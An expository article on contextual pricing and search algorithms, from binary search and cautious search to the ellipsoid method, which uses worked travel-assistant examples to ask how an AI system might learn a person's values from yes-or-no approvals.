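# What contextual pricing algorithms show about learning human values from yes or no answers

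## The pricing problem and how it resembles learning values

Contextual pricing is a problem in online learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that must act while they are still learning. A seller receives a series of items, each different, and must set a price for each one as it arrives. The buyer answers yes or no to that price. The seller never finds out what the item was worth to the buyer, so it must use these answers to work out how much the buyer cares about each feature of the items. The same mathematics has uses besides pricing, so the more general problem is called contextual search.

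An AI system that asks a person to approve its proposals also receives yes or no answers, as a seller does when offering a price. The pricing literature is interesting to anyone who wants such a system to learn what the person values, because it has theorems that bound how much a learner can lose while learning, under explicit assumptions. For now the resemblance is a hypothesis, because those assumptions may not describe how people approve proposals.

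### One round at a time

Contextual search generalizes binary search, in which a searcher looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1. The searcher guesses the midpoint, learns whether the number is higher or lower, and repeats this on the remaining interval. Ten guesses shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length, and in general about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ guesses leave an error of at most $\varepsilon$. In contextual search, a list of numbers is hidden instead, and someone other than the searcher chooses which combination of them each guess is about.

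Write $d$ for the number of features. Before play begins, nature fixes the hidden value vector $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d)$, one weight per feature, whose length is at most some known number $R$. Then, for each round $t = 1, \dots, T$:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives. It lists the features of the item on offer, scaled so that its length is at most 1, and the learner sees all of it.
2. The learner posts a threshold $p_t$.
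3. The answer is yes if $\theta \cdot x_t \ge p_t$, and no otherwise.
4. The learner records the answer, and the next context arrives.

The item's true value is $\theta \cdot x_t$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing*, a set of slides (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme), uses the example of an estate agent. A house with two bedrooms, one bathroom, no fireplace and a Brooklyn address becomes the list (2, 1, 0, 1, …), and $\theta$ holds what the market pays for a bedroom, a bathroom, a fireplace and a Brooklyn address. The agent names a price, and the house sells or does not. If it sells at 500,000 dollars, the agent learns that it was worth at least that much, but not whether it would have sold for 600,000.

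In *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*, the newest statement of the model, Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026) specify that the learner observes neither the target value nor its own loss, only whether the threshold was too high or too low. This limited feedback is most of what makes the problem hard. By contrast, a spam filter whose user corrects its errors receives the right label after each guess, so it can tell whether it was wrong. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) draw this contrast with ordinary classification in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* and argue that it makes the standard methods hard to borrow. A yes to a price is no evidence that the price was a good one, because it may have been far too low.

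This setup relies heavily on the assumptions that value is linear in the features, so an extra bedroom adds the same amount to every house, and that $\theta$ stays the same in every round. Most of the later papers assume almost nothing about the contexts, and let an imaginary opponent choose them in whatever order hurts the learner most. This is useful in practice because features in real markets come bundled together, and a feature can be absent for months and then suddenly matter. A guarantee that holds for the worst order also covers these cases.

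### Songs, advertisements, rooms and doses

The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton with starting the study of learning from posted prices. In their version of the problem, which is not contextual, a seller has an unlimited supply of one item, such as a song, and meets a series of buyers who each want at most one copy. In the simplest of their paper's three settings, every buyer values the song equally, and the seller's task is essentially a binary search for that value in which each price tried affects revenue.

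*Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2014) added contexts to the pricing problem in a study of online advertising sales. When someone opens a web page, an exchange sends information about the visitor and the page to several advertisers, who bid for the right to show an ad. Advertisers are selective, so many of these auctions end up with a single bidder. The publisher's income then depends entirely on the reserve price, the least it will accept, and the auction becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one buyer. The paper assumes that contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It also considers buyers who refuse a fair price now to get a lower one later. The basic model rules out this behavior by assuming that every answer is honest.

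In the journal version of *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing*, first submitted in 2016, Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme (2020) dropped the assumption that contexts are random and let them arrive in any order. Their main example is Airbnb, which offers to set nightly prices for hosts. Stays differ in place, date and amenities, and an unbooked night earns nothing and cannot be sold later. Their other examples are flash-sale websites for luxury goods and banks that quote an interest rate to a borrower, who accepts or declines.

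The same problem arises in medicine, where there is no seller. Lobel and colleagues note that the right dose of some anticoagulants varies by up to a factor of ten between patients. A doctor who sets a dose from a patient's clinical and genetic data may learn afterwards only whether it was too low or too high. Here the patient's data are the context, the ideal dose is the threshold, and $\theta$ holds the coefficients that turn the data into the ideal dose. *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedbacks* (2021) describes a variant in which a human expert looks at a proposed radiation dose and says whether it is too high or too low, so the algorithm learns from a person's judgement, one bit at a time.

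### What the learner keeps track of

Most algorithms for the problem maintain a knowledge set, which Paes Leme and Schneider (2018), in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, define as all the vectors consistent with the answers so far. Call it $K_t$. It starts as everything the learner considers possible, for instance every vector of length at most $R$. After a yes the learner keeps

$$K_{t+1} = \{v \in K_t : v \cdot x_t \ge p_t\},$$

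and after a no it keeps the vectors with $v \cdot x_t \le p_t$. Throwing out the rest is a cut. With two features the knowledge set is a region on a sheet of paper and each cut runs along a straight line; with three features the cut is a flat plane through a solid. The context fixes the tilt of the line. The learner controls only how far to slide it. As *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) points out, such cuts are irrevocable, so methods of this kind can afford very few wrong answers.

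How uncertain the learner is depends on the item in front of it. For a context $x$, the knowledge set allows a lowest and a highest possible value, and the gap between them is the width:

$$w(K, x) = \max_{v \in K} v \cdot x \; - \; \min_{v \in K} v \cdot x.$$

If a seller has priced many flats but no farms, the same knowledge set may give a small width for the next flat and a very large one for the next farm. Pricing at the bottom of the range guarantees a sale but teaches the seller nothing, because it already knew the answer would be yes. A price in the middle always rules out part of the knowledge set, but it risks losing the sale.

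Regret adds up what the ignorance cost:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta \cdot x_t,\, p_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss in a single round, such as the revenue a seller missed. A learner who knew $\theta$ from the start would post $p_t = \theta \cdot x_t$ every time and have a regret of zero. The real learner cannot even compute its own regret, since that would take the values it never sees. Regret is a theorist's quantity. A typical theorem states that for every possible $\theta$ and every order of contexts, the regret of some algorithm stays below a stated amount.

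### Reading a price as a request for approval

To apply the model to human values, let $\theta$ be how much a person cares about each feature of an outcome. The context $x_t$ describes a proposal by those same features, and the threshold $p_t$ is the burden the proposal would place on the person, in money, time or risk. The person says yes when the proposal is worth at least that much to them, and the system uses the answer to cut its knowledge set. The single advertiser is the closest commercial case because the same party answers every round. The responses reveal what that advertiser wants, just as a user's responses to an assistant reveal what the user wants, whereas a house sale reveals something about a market.

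Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) have already applied this kind of search to human standards, at least in theory, in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*. They imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot write down the rule. An algorithm chooses among people, say loan applicants, and ought to give similar people similar chances, with the regulator judging who counts as similar. After each round, the regulator points out the pairs whom the algorithm treated too differently, without saying by how much. Gillen and colleagues turn the task into the search problem of Lobel and colleagues and prove that the number of serious violations grows only logarithmically with the precision demanded. They assume that the regulator never errs and that his sense of similarity can be expressed as distance after a linear stretching of the features.

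*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) is closer still to learning values, and its first author also worked on the 2014 advertising paper. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Here a hidden vector $\theta$ represents a person's safety concerns and general preferences, which stay the same across tasks, while each task adds its own known goal. In the paper's example, a self-driving car earns its reward for parallel parking but boxes in the neighbours. The agent proposes a way of acting, and the person signals whether it falls short of the best by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The paper is explicitly motivated by AI safety, and its algorithm cuts a knowledge set much as the pricing algorithms do.

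But their agent gets much more help than a seller does. When a proposal falls short, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Satisfaction is also a stronger signal than a sale, because it means that the proposal was nearly the best available, whereas a buyer's yes means only that the price was not too high. An approval button in ordinary use is more like the buyer's yes. People click "approve" on things that are good enough, so a system that took every click to mean "nearly the best" would draw the wrong conclusions about what they value.

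The mapping therefore has precedents, but they share its weak point, which is the assumption that the answers faithfully reflect a fixed standard. This is a convenient simplification when pricing a house, but when applied to a person it is a substantive claim about how approval relates to value, and it could well be false.

### A travel assistant's first question

Suppose an assistant asks permission to spend an amount $p$ on a trip, over and above what the traveller's usual trip costs. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live test of a similar request, in which the traveller approved the specific booking and amount before an AI agent paid for the flight. A trip has two features: hours saved, in units of ten hours, and comfort, on a scale where 1 is a full step up from the usual. Money is in units of 1,000 dollars. The traveller's hidden weights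 are $\theta = (0.6, 0.3)$, so an hour saved is worth 60 dollars and a full step up in comfort is worth 300. The assistant knows only that $\theta$ has length at most 1.

If we plot the weight on hours horizontally and the weight on comfort vertically, that starting knowledge is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The left half of the disc, where the weight on hours is negative, belongs there because some people like long train journeys and the assistant cannot yet rule out that this person is one of them.

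The first proposal saves eight hours and adds 0.6 of a step in comfort, so $x_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Its true value is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.66$, or 660 dollars. As far as the assistant can tell, the value could be anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. Suppose it posts the midpoint, $p_1 = 0$, which means asking whether it may book the trip at no extra cost. (A real assistant would usually have to accept the airline's fare.) The traveller says yes because 0.66 is more than 0.

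The cut runs through the centre of the disc, perpendicular to $x_1$, from (−0.6, 0.8) at the upper left to (0.6, −0.8) at the lower right. It removes everything below and to the left of that line, leaving the upper-right half of the disc, which contains the true weights (0.6, 0.3). The width for this trip has dropped from 2 to 1, so the assistant now puts the trip's value between 0 and 1,000 dollars.

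The assistant could have learned more by asking about a higher threshold. The traveller would also have said yes at 0.5, which would have left only about a fifth of the disc. But the assistant could not have known that in advance, and a no at 0.5 would have left the other four fifths. At 0.7 the traveller would have said no because of a 40-dollar difference, which the assistant would not have seen.

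The first answer may reveal very little about other trips. For example, the trip $x = (0.6, -0.8)$ saves six hours but is much less comfortable. Its direction runs along the flat side of the half-disc, which is as long as the disc was wide, so the width for this trip is still 2. The traveller could even dislike saving time. The corner of the half-disc at (−0.6, 0.8) represents someone who dislikes saving time and loves comfort. That person would also have said yes to the first trip, even though it is worth exactly nothing to them.

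## Three ways to count a mistake

In the travel example, the trip was worth 660 dollars to the traveller. If the learner asks 700, it is off by only 40 but the traveller says no. If it asks 600, it is off by 60 but the traveller says yes. The loss function $\ell$ determines which mistake is worse, and the literature on contextual search mostly uses three such functions. The learner gets the same yes or no under all three, but the best way to search depends on which one is used.

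The ε-ball loss is a count of misjudgements:

$$\ell(\theta \cdot x, p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\theta \cdot x - p| > \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Lobel and colleagues have drug doses in mind for the $\varepsilon$-ball loss, where any dose within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal is good enough. The loss also suits a person with a definite tolerance. Someone whose assistant books their meetings may not mind ten minutes more or less than they wanted, and may be equally annoyed by any larger difference.

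The absolute loss is the size of the error:

$$\ell(\theta \cdot x, p) = |\theta \cdot x - p|.$$

With a thermostat that learns from complaints, for example, two degrees too warm is as bad as two degrees too cold, and twice as bad as one degree off.

The pricing loss is the revenue that the seller missed:

$$\ell(\theta \cdot x, p) = \theta \cdot x - p \cdot \mathbf{1}\{p \le \theta \cdot x\},$$

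where the factor $\mathbf{1}\{p \le \theta \cdot x\}$ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if not. Paes Leme and Schneider call this loss "highly asymmetric". A price that is too low by a small amount costs the seller that small amount, while a price that is too high by the same amount can cost the whole sale.

With a tolerance of 50 dollars, the losses for three possible asks about the 660-dollar trip are as follows.

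| Ask | Answer | ε-ball loss | Absolute loss | Pricing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | yes | 1 | 660 dollars | 660 dollars |
| 600 dollars | yes | 1 | 60 dollars | 60 dollars |
| 700 dollars | no | 0 | 40 dollars | 660 dollars |

Asking for 700 is the best of the three by the first two measures, but by the pricing loss it is as bad as asking for nothing.

Pricing loss should be used with care when the system is supposed to serve the person answering. If the traveller pays 600 dollars for a trip worth 660, the pricing loss is 60 dollars, which is a loss to the seller but a gain to the traveller. The formula fits better when the person also benefits from accepting a larger proposal. Suppose an assistant offers to rewrite a report, and the author accepts any rewrite up to a certain extent but rejects anything more drastic. A small rewrite improves the report a little, but one that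 goes slightly too far doesn't improve it at all because the author discards the whole rewrite.

### Searching for a single number

If items have only one feature, and every item has the same amount of it, the contexts don't matter and $\theta$ is just a number, say between 0 and 1. Binary search guesses the midpoint of the interval of possible values, and each answer halves that interval. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ guesses, every further midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$ and the mistakes stop. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, six guesses are enough.

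No other rule can do much better. Suppose an opponent has not yet settled on $\theta$ and always gives the answer that leaves the longer part of the interval, so at least $L/2$ of an interval of length $L$ remains. The opponent can also discard every value within $\varepsilon$ of the guess, which leaves at least $L/2 - \varepsilon$, and the guess was a mistake for every remaining value. The opponent can repeat this about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ times before the interval runs out, and any $\theta$ in the final piece would have produced the same answers.

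Bisection also works well for the absolute loss. Its first guess is off by at most 1/2, the next by at most 1/4, and so on, so the total loss is at most 1 however long the game lasts. A constant total is the best possible, because the first guess is made with no information and some loss is unavoidable. Paes Leme and Schneider prove that the total also stays constant for any positive power of the error, such as its square.

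Pricing is harder because every guess above $\theta$ loses the sale. Cohen and colleagues analyse the obvious strategy, which is to bisect until the interval has length $\varepsilon$ and from then on charge the price at its lower end, which the buyer is certain to accept. Each bisecting round costs at most 1 and each later round at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{Regret} \le \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \left(T - \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\varepsilon.$$

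If the seller stops at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with a million rounds to play, the second term allows a loss of almost 10,000. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/T$ reduces that term to about 1, but it requires $\log_2 T$ bisections, and most of them may end in a refusal. Suppose the true value is slightly above 0.75. The buyer accepts 0.5 and 0.75, then refuses 0.875, 0.8125 and every later midpoint because each is too high. With a million rounds, the seller loses 0.75 on each of 18 refusals and 0.25 on the sale at 0.5, for a total of about 13.75.

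### Kleinberg and Leighton's cautious search

Kleinberg and Leighton found a way to avoid most of these refusals. Suppose the seller knows that the value lies in an interval that starts at $a$ and has length $\Delta$. The seller charges about $a + \Delta^2$ instead of the midpoint. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the price is only 0.0001 above what the buyer is certain to pay. The buyer will probably accept, and the seller will learn very little. But if the buyer refuses, the seller learns from one lost sale that the value lies in the bottom hundredth of the interval.

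The proof, which Paes Leme and Schneider reproduce, divides the game into phases. In each phase the price goes up by a fixed step, equal to the square of the greatest length the interval can have in that phase. Take a phase that starts at length $\Delta$ with a step of $\Delta^2$:

- Each yes removes $\Delta^2$ from the interval, so there can be at most $\Delta / \Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$ of them. Each costs at most $\Delta$, because the value is no further than that above the price. Together they cost at most 1.
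- A no costs at most 1. It also ends the phase, because it leaves an interval of length at most $\Delta^2$.

So each phase adds at most 2 to the regret, however many rounds it lasts. The interval's maximum length in successive phases is 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. After about $\log_2 \log_2 T$ squarings, the length falls below $1/T$, and the seller can charge the lower end of the interval and lose at most 1 in total over the remaining rounds. The total regret is therefore of order $\log\log T$.

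A step of $\Delta^2$ is right because it balances the two kinds of cost. With a step of $s$, the yeses in a phase can cost up to $\Delta^2/s$ in total. If $s$ is much smaller than $\Delta^2$, they can cost more than a refusal. If $s$ is much larger, a refusal leaves a longer interval, and the seller needs more phases.

For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\log_2 T$ is about 20 and $\log_2 \log_2 T$ is about 4. For a trillion rounds, they are about 40 and 5. These figures leave out constant factors, but the cautious seller's advantage also shows up in the actual losses. With a million rounds and a value slightly above 0.75, a cautious seller who opens at 0.5 gets four refusals and loses about 3.25 in total, while a seller using bisection gets 18 refusals and loses about 13.75.

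Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order than $\log\log T$. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) notes that their result assumes a buyer who does not exploit the seller's behaviour. The result also requires a fixed valuation. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) states that no algorithm can keep the regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ if each buyer's valuation is an independent random draw.

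Cautious search loses little revenue, but it can be slow to find out what someone wants. If the value is at the very top of the interval, the phase that starts at length 1/256 takes 255 acceptances in a row, while bisection would shrink the interval as far in eight questions. An assistant that copied cautious search would keep asking for slightly more than the person had already agreed to. That makes sense if a refusal wastes the whole proposal, as with the discarded rewrite, but not for a thermostat, where slightly too warm is no worse than slightly too cold. A designer therefore has to decide which errors matter to the person before choosing how the system should ask, and can't determine this from the yes or no answers.

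### Showing one feature at a time

The results for one feature also show how hard the problem must be with many. Suppose the first item has only feature 1, the second only feature 2, and so on, starting again after feature $d$. An answer about feature 1 depends only on $\theta_1$, so it contains no information about the other weights. The learner is then playing $d$ separate one-feature games, and its total loss is the sum of its losses in each.

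For pricing, each game lasts $T/d$ rounds and costs at least order $\log\log(T/d)$. When $T$ is much larger than $d$, the total is at least

$$\Omega(d \log\log T),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least this much, up to a constant factor".

For the ε-ball loss, Lobel and colleagues take account of the limit on the length of $\theta$. If that length is at most 1, the weights cannot all be close to 1, but a cube with sides of length $1/\sqrt{d}$ does fit inside the ball of possible vectors. Within the cube each weight can vary independently over an interval of length $1/\sqrt{d}$, and finding it to within $\varepsilon$ takes order $\log(1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}))$ mistakes. The $d$ searches together cost at least

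$$\Omega\!\left(d \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression is less than 7 for one feature, about 108 for 25 features, and zero for 10,000, if the logarithm is base 2. With 10,000 features, no single weight in the cube can be larger than 0.01, so a learner that always guessed zero would never be off by more than $\varepsilon$.

The pricing bound in Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider's *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (2020) assumes a different scale, where each weight can range from −1 to 1 and the absolute values of a context's entries add up to at most 1. On that scale, the same argument gives a lower bound of order $d$ for the absolute loss. If $\theta$ must lie in the unit ball, this lower bound falls to $\sqrt{d}$, because an opponent can toss a coin to set each weight to plus or minus $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the first guess about each feature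 loses $1/\sqrt{d}$ on average. Cosson and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this is the true order, with an algorithm whose expected total loss is at most $12\sqrt{d}$.

These lower bounds don't depend on a malicious choice of contexts. Lobel and colleagues point out that their bound still holds if the features come up at random, and even if the learner knows the whole sequence in advance. The problem is hard because the weights are unrelated. In this model, knowing how much a traveller would pay to save an hour doesn't help predict how much they would pay for comfort. To learn a person's values with fewer mistakes, a system has to assume some connection between those values, and it may be wrong about that connection.

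### Features that never appear

A learner can have very low regret and still not know $\theta$, because features may appear together or not appear until the last few rounds. Cohen and colleagues therefore reject the natural plan of learning $\theta$ first and using it afterwards. Their seller decides separately for each item, and experiments only if the range of possible values for that item is still wide.

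Suppose every trip on offer has the context $(0.7, 0.7)$, saving time and adding comfort in equal measure. A traveller with weights $(0.6, 0.3)$ and a traveller with weights $(0.3, 0.6)$ both value this trip at 630 dollars, so they will always give the same answers. The assistant soon learns what such trips are worth and makes almost no further mistakes, but it never learns which traveller it is serving. Then the fast but uncomfortable trip from the earlier example comes up, with context $(0.6, -0.8)$. It is worth 120 dollars to the first traveller, but the second would need 300 dollars in compensation to take it.

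The regret guarantee still holds in this case, because it limits the total loss over all rounds, including whatever the assistant loses when the new kind of trip arrives. But it does not limit when the losses come. A million well-judged proposals are no evidence that the system will judge the next one well if it involves a feature, or a combination of features, that has not come up before.

Learning $\theta$ itself would require choosing the questions. Cohen and colleagues compare the seller's problem with conjoint analysis, a market research method in which the researcher designs a survey to find out what people prefer. The researcher can separate the value of time from the value of comfort by inventing a trip that has one without the other, while the seller can only set a price for whatever comes next.

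### A limited charge for each mistake

All of these bounds rely on a cap on the loss from one mistake. In the proof of the cautious search, a refusal loses the seller at most 1 because the value is at most 1. Cohen and colleagues count a loss of at most $R$ for each round in which the seller experiments, so their final bound has $R$ as a factor. Liu and colleagues also rely on a bounded loss per round.

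This is realistic for a seller. An unsold room costs one night's income, and the seller can try again the next night. Similarly, a person who refuses a proposal loses only the benefit of that proposal. The formula for the pricing loss contains nothing worse, because an honest yes means that the proposal was worth at least what was asked in return. It has no term for an accepted proposal that then does serious damage, such as deleting files that turn out to be the only copies.

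Medicine shows the problem more clearly because the patient takes the dose before anyone learns whether it was right. The ε-ball loss counts a fatal overdose as 1, the same as a dose just outside the tolerance. The absolute loss counts the overdose more heavily, but only in proportion to the error. With either loss, no mistake in this model can end the game or make later rounds worse.

One could try to include such harms by raising the cap on the loss from a single mistake from 1 to $M$. The bound for the cautious search then grows in proportion, to order $M \log\log T$. This bound is valid for any finite $M$, but when $M$ is large it may not be useful, because it allows several mistakes of the worst kind. If $M$ has no limit, the theorem gives no bound.

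## Binary search with many features and the ellipsoid method

With one feature, the learner halves an interval. With many features the knowledge set is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the obvious way to extend binary search is to halve the range of values that the polytope allows for whichever item has just arrived. Cohen and colleagues call this algorithm PolytopePricing. Its only setting is a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a round goes as follows:

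1. The learner computes the lowest and highest values, $\underline{b}_t$ and $\bar{b}_t$, that the knowledge set allows for the context $x_t$.
2. If the gap $\bar{b}_t - \underline{b}_t$ is more than $\varepsilon$, the learner posts the midpoint and cuts the knowledge set according to the answer. The midpoint is the explore threshold.
3. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the learner posts $\underline{b}_t$, which the buyer is certain to accept, and leaves the knowledge set alone. This is the exploit threshold.

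The learner makes this choice separately for each item, so a seller can exploit on flats and explore on farms in the same week. A long run of acceptances doesn't indicate success, because the learner sets the exploit threshold so that it will be accepted.

PolytopePricing is slow because step 1 requires solving two optimisation problems whose list of constraints grows with every cut, but its regret is a more serious problem.

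### Twenty-eight refusals in a row

Suppose an airline sells eight optional extras, and an assistant knows that each is worth between 100 and 200 dollars to a traveller. Each is actually worth 100 dollars. Every proposal combines two extras, so it could be worth 200 to 400 dollars. The assistant asks 300 dollars, and the traveller refuses.

The next proposal pairs one extra from the first proposal with a new one. Both could still be worth 200 dollars, because the first pair could then be worth 200 + 100 = 300, which the refusal only just allows. The range for the new pair is therefore still 200 to 400, so the assistant asks 300 again and the traveller refuses again. The same reasoning applies to every new pair. Eight extras make 28 pairs, so the assistant can be refused 28 times in a row and lose a 200-dollar sale each time. Eight questions about single extras, at 150 dollars each, would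 have halved the range for every extra.

In the general version, which Cohen and colleagues give in an online appendix, each proposal contains a quarter of the $d$ features, and any two proposals share at most $d/8$ of them. Earlier answers don't narrow the range for a new proposal, and each refusal loses the learner a quarter of $R$. Changing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't help. If it is so large that the learner never explores, the opponent makes every feature worth its maximum, and the learner sells everything at half its value.

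The number of such proposals grows exponentially with $d$, and so does the worst-case regret. Cohen and colleagues put the growth at about $1.2^d$, a figure they repeat in a short summary, *Ellipsoids for Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2017). Their proof doesn't support that rate, because it underestimates how often two random quarters overlap too much. With 80 features this happens about once in 1,250 draws, while their estimate, which falls like $1.69^{-d}$, gives roughly one in $10^{18}$. A direct count guarantees growth of only about $1.05^d$, leaving out factors that change more slowly. This is still exponential, but it takes more features for the number of proposals to become large. The count guarantees over 1,200 proposals with 80 features and about 30 billion with 400.

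The refusals reveal so little because the midpoint of the range can be a poor place to cut. In the airline example, every combination in which each extra is worth at most 150 dollars is consistent with all 28 refusals. Those combinations make up $1/2^8$ of the original volume, so the 28 cuts remove no more than eight cuts that each halved the volume would. The remaining region has long, thin corners, and for each new pair one of those corners keeps the highest possible value at 400.

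### Rounding up to an ellipsoid

Cohen and colleagues fix the algorithm by adding one step. After each cut, the learner replaces what is left with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, called the Löwner–John ellipsoid. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, or an ellipse if there are two features. The idea comes from Leonid Khachiyan, who used it in 1979 to prove that computers can solve linear programs efficiently. Amin, Jiang and Singh also use it for repeated inverse reinforcement learning.

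A centre $a$ and a $d \times d$ matrix $A$ describe the whole ellipsoid:

$$E(A, a) = \{\theta : (\theta - a)^\top A^{-1} (\theta - a) \le 1\}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are the squares of the ellipsoid's radii. When the axes line up with the features, $A$ is just a list of squared radii along the diagonal. The algorithm, EllipsoidPricing, starts with any ellipsoid that contains every possible $\theta$, such as the ball of radius $R$. When a context $x$ arrives, the value must lie between

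$$\underline{b} = a \cdot x - \sqrt{x^\top A x} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{b} = a \cdot x + \sqrt{x^\top A x},$$

a gap of $2\sqrt{x^\top A x}$. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the learner posts $\underline{b}$ and changes nothing. Otherwise it posts the midpoint, $a \cdot x$, which cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. To find the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, the learner computes

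$$b = \frac{Ax}{\sqrt{x^\top A x}},$$

which points from the centre to the place on the surface where the value is highest. The new centre is

$$a + \frac{b}{d+1} \text{ after a yes}, \qquad a - \frac{b}{d+1} \text{ after a no},$$

and in both cases the new matrix is

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 - 1}\left(A - \frac{2}{d+1}\, b b^\top\right).$$

The subtraction shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction the question was about. The factor in front, slightly more than 1, then stretches it in every direction. The formula works only with two or more features, since with one the ellipsoid is an interval.

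The learner no longer has to solve linear programs or store past answers. It keeps one matrix and one vector, whose sizes don't depend on the number of rounds. Niu, Zheng and colleagues timed the algorithm on a workstation at about 3.5 milliseconds per item with 1,024 features (*Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets*, 2019).

### Three trips

This example uses the same traveller, with hidden weights $(0.6, 0.3)$, and restarts from the disc of radius 1, with $a = (0, 0)$ and $A$ the identity matrix. The tolerance is 0.05, or 50 dollars.

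The first trip is $x = (1, 0)$, which saves ten hours with no change in comfort. The gap is 2, so the assistant explores at the midpoint, 0, by asking to book the trip at no extra cost. The trip is worth 600 dollars, so the traveller says yes. Here $b = (1, 0)$, and with $d = 2$ the centre moves to $(1/3, 0)$. The new matrix is

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{4}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{2}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 4/9 & 0 \\ 0 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

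so the radii are 2/3 for hours and about 1.155 for comfort. The cut removed half of the disc, but the ellipse has 77% of the disc's area. It includes weights on hours as low as −1/3, which the traveller's answer has just ruled out, and weights on comfort above 1, which were impossible from the start. For a trip that changes only comfort, the gap has actually grown, from 2 to 2.31.

The second trip is of that kind, with $x = (0, 1)$, a full step up in comfort and no time saved. The midpoint is 0 again, and the traveller, who values the trip at 300 dollars, says yes. Now $b = (0, 1.155)$, and the update gives a centre of about $(0.33, 0.38)$ and a radius of 0.77 in every direction, so the ellipse is a disc again, smaller than the first and centred closer to the true weights.

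The new disc has 59% of the original disc's area, although the two answers leave only a quarter of the original. The extra area matters less than it appears to. For the fast but uncomfortable trip $(0.6, -0.8)$, the possible values in the quarter-disc range from −0.8 to 0.6, a width of 1.4, compared with 1.54 in the new disc.

Suppose this trip comes third. The midpoint is about −0.11, so the assistant offers the traveller 110 dollars to take it. The trip is already worth 120 dollars to the traveller, who says yes, and the centre moves to about $(0.49, 0.18)$. After three questions, the centre is 0.16 away from the true weights, down from 0.67 at the start.

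### What the extra vectors are for

Rounding up puts back value vectors that the learner knows to be wrong, but the resulting ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre, so the midpoint of the range always cuts the volume exactly in half, whatever the context. Cohen and colleagues describe this as regularising the set. An ellipsoid also has no corners for an opponent to exploit.

In the airline example, the smallest ball around all the possible weights has its centre at 150 dollars for each extra, so the first ask for a pair is 300, as before. After the refusal, the centre drops to about 139 for those two extras. If the next pair contains one of them, the assistant asks 289 instead of 300. Each refusal lowers the ask for every later pair that shares an extra with the refused one, whereas with PolytopePricing the assistant asks 300 all 28 times.

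### Why the exploring comes to an end

The proof compares two bounds on the volume of the ellipsoid. The upper bound comes from Khachiyan's result that each cut, including the rounding up, multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2d)}$. With two features this is 0.78, just above the 0.77 in the example. After $n$ exploring rounds, the volume is at most $e^{-n/(2d)}$ times its starting volume.

A small volume is not enough, however, because a thin ellipsoid can still be long. Suppose the assistant explored on ten trips that only saved time. Each cut would multiply the radius for hours by 2/3 and the radius for comfort by 1.155. After the ten cuts, the radius would be 0.017 for hours and 4.2 for comfort, and the area would be 7% of the original. The assistant would know the value of an hour almost exactly, but its range for comfort would be about four times as wide as before the first question.

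The tolerance $\varepsilon$ prevents this, because the learner stops cutting in a direction once the gap there is small. Niu and colleagues prove that this rule is necessary for a data broker who must not sell below a given reserve price. In their proof, an opponent sets the reserve prices so that every sale in the first half of the game cuts the ellipsoid along the same axis. If the broker uses these answers even when the gap is small, the other axes grow exponentially, and the broker needs a number of rounds proportional to $T$ to shrink them again. With two features, 1,000 needless cuts lead to at least 200 extra exploring rounds.

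If the learner follows the rule, the smallest radius can't collapse. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two steps:

- A single cut multiplies the smallest radius by at least $d/(d+1)$. The worst case is a context that points exactly along the narrowest axis.
- Once the smallest radius is down to $\varepsilon/(20d)$, exploring cannot reduce it any further. The learner explores only if the gap is more than $\varepsilon$, so the context must point mostly along the longer axes. Such a cut hardly touches the narrow axes, and the stretching in the update more than makes up for it.

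Together they imply that no radius ever falls below $\varepsilon/(20(d+1))$. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its $d$ radii, and the game starts inside a ball of radius $R$. After $n$ exploring rounds,

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{20R(d+1)}\right)^d \le \frac{\text{volume now}}{\text{volume at the start}} \le e^{-n/(2d)}.$$

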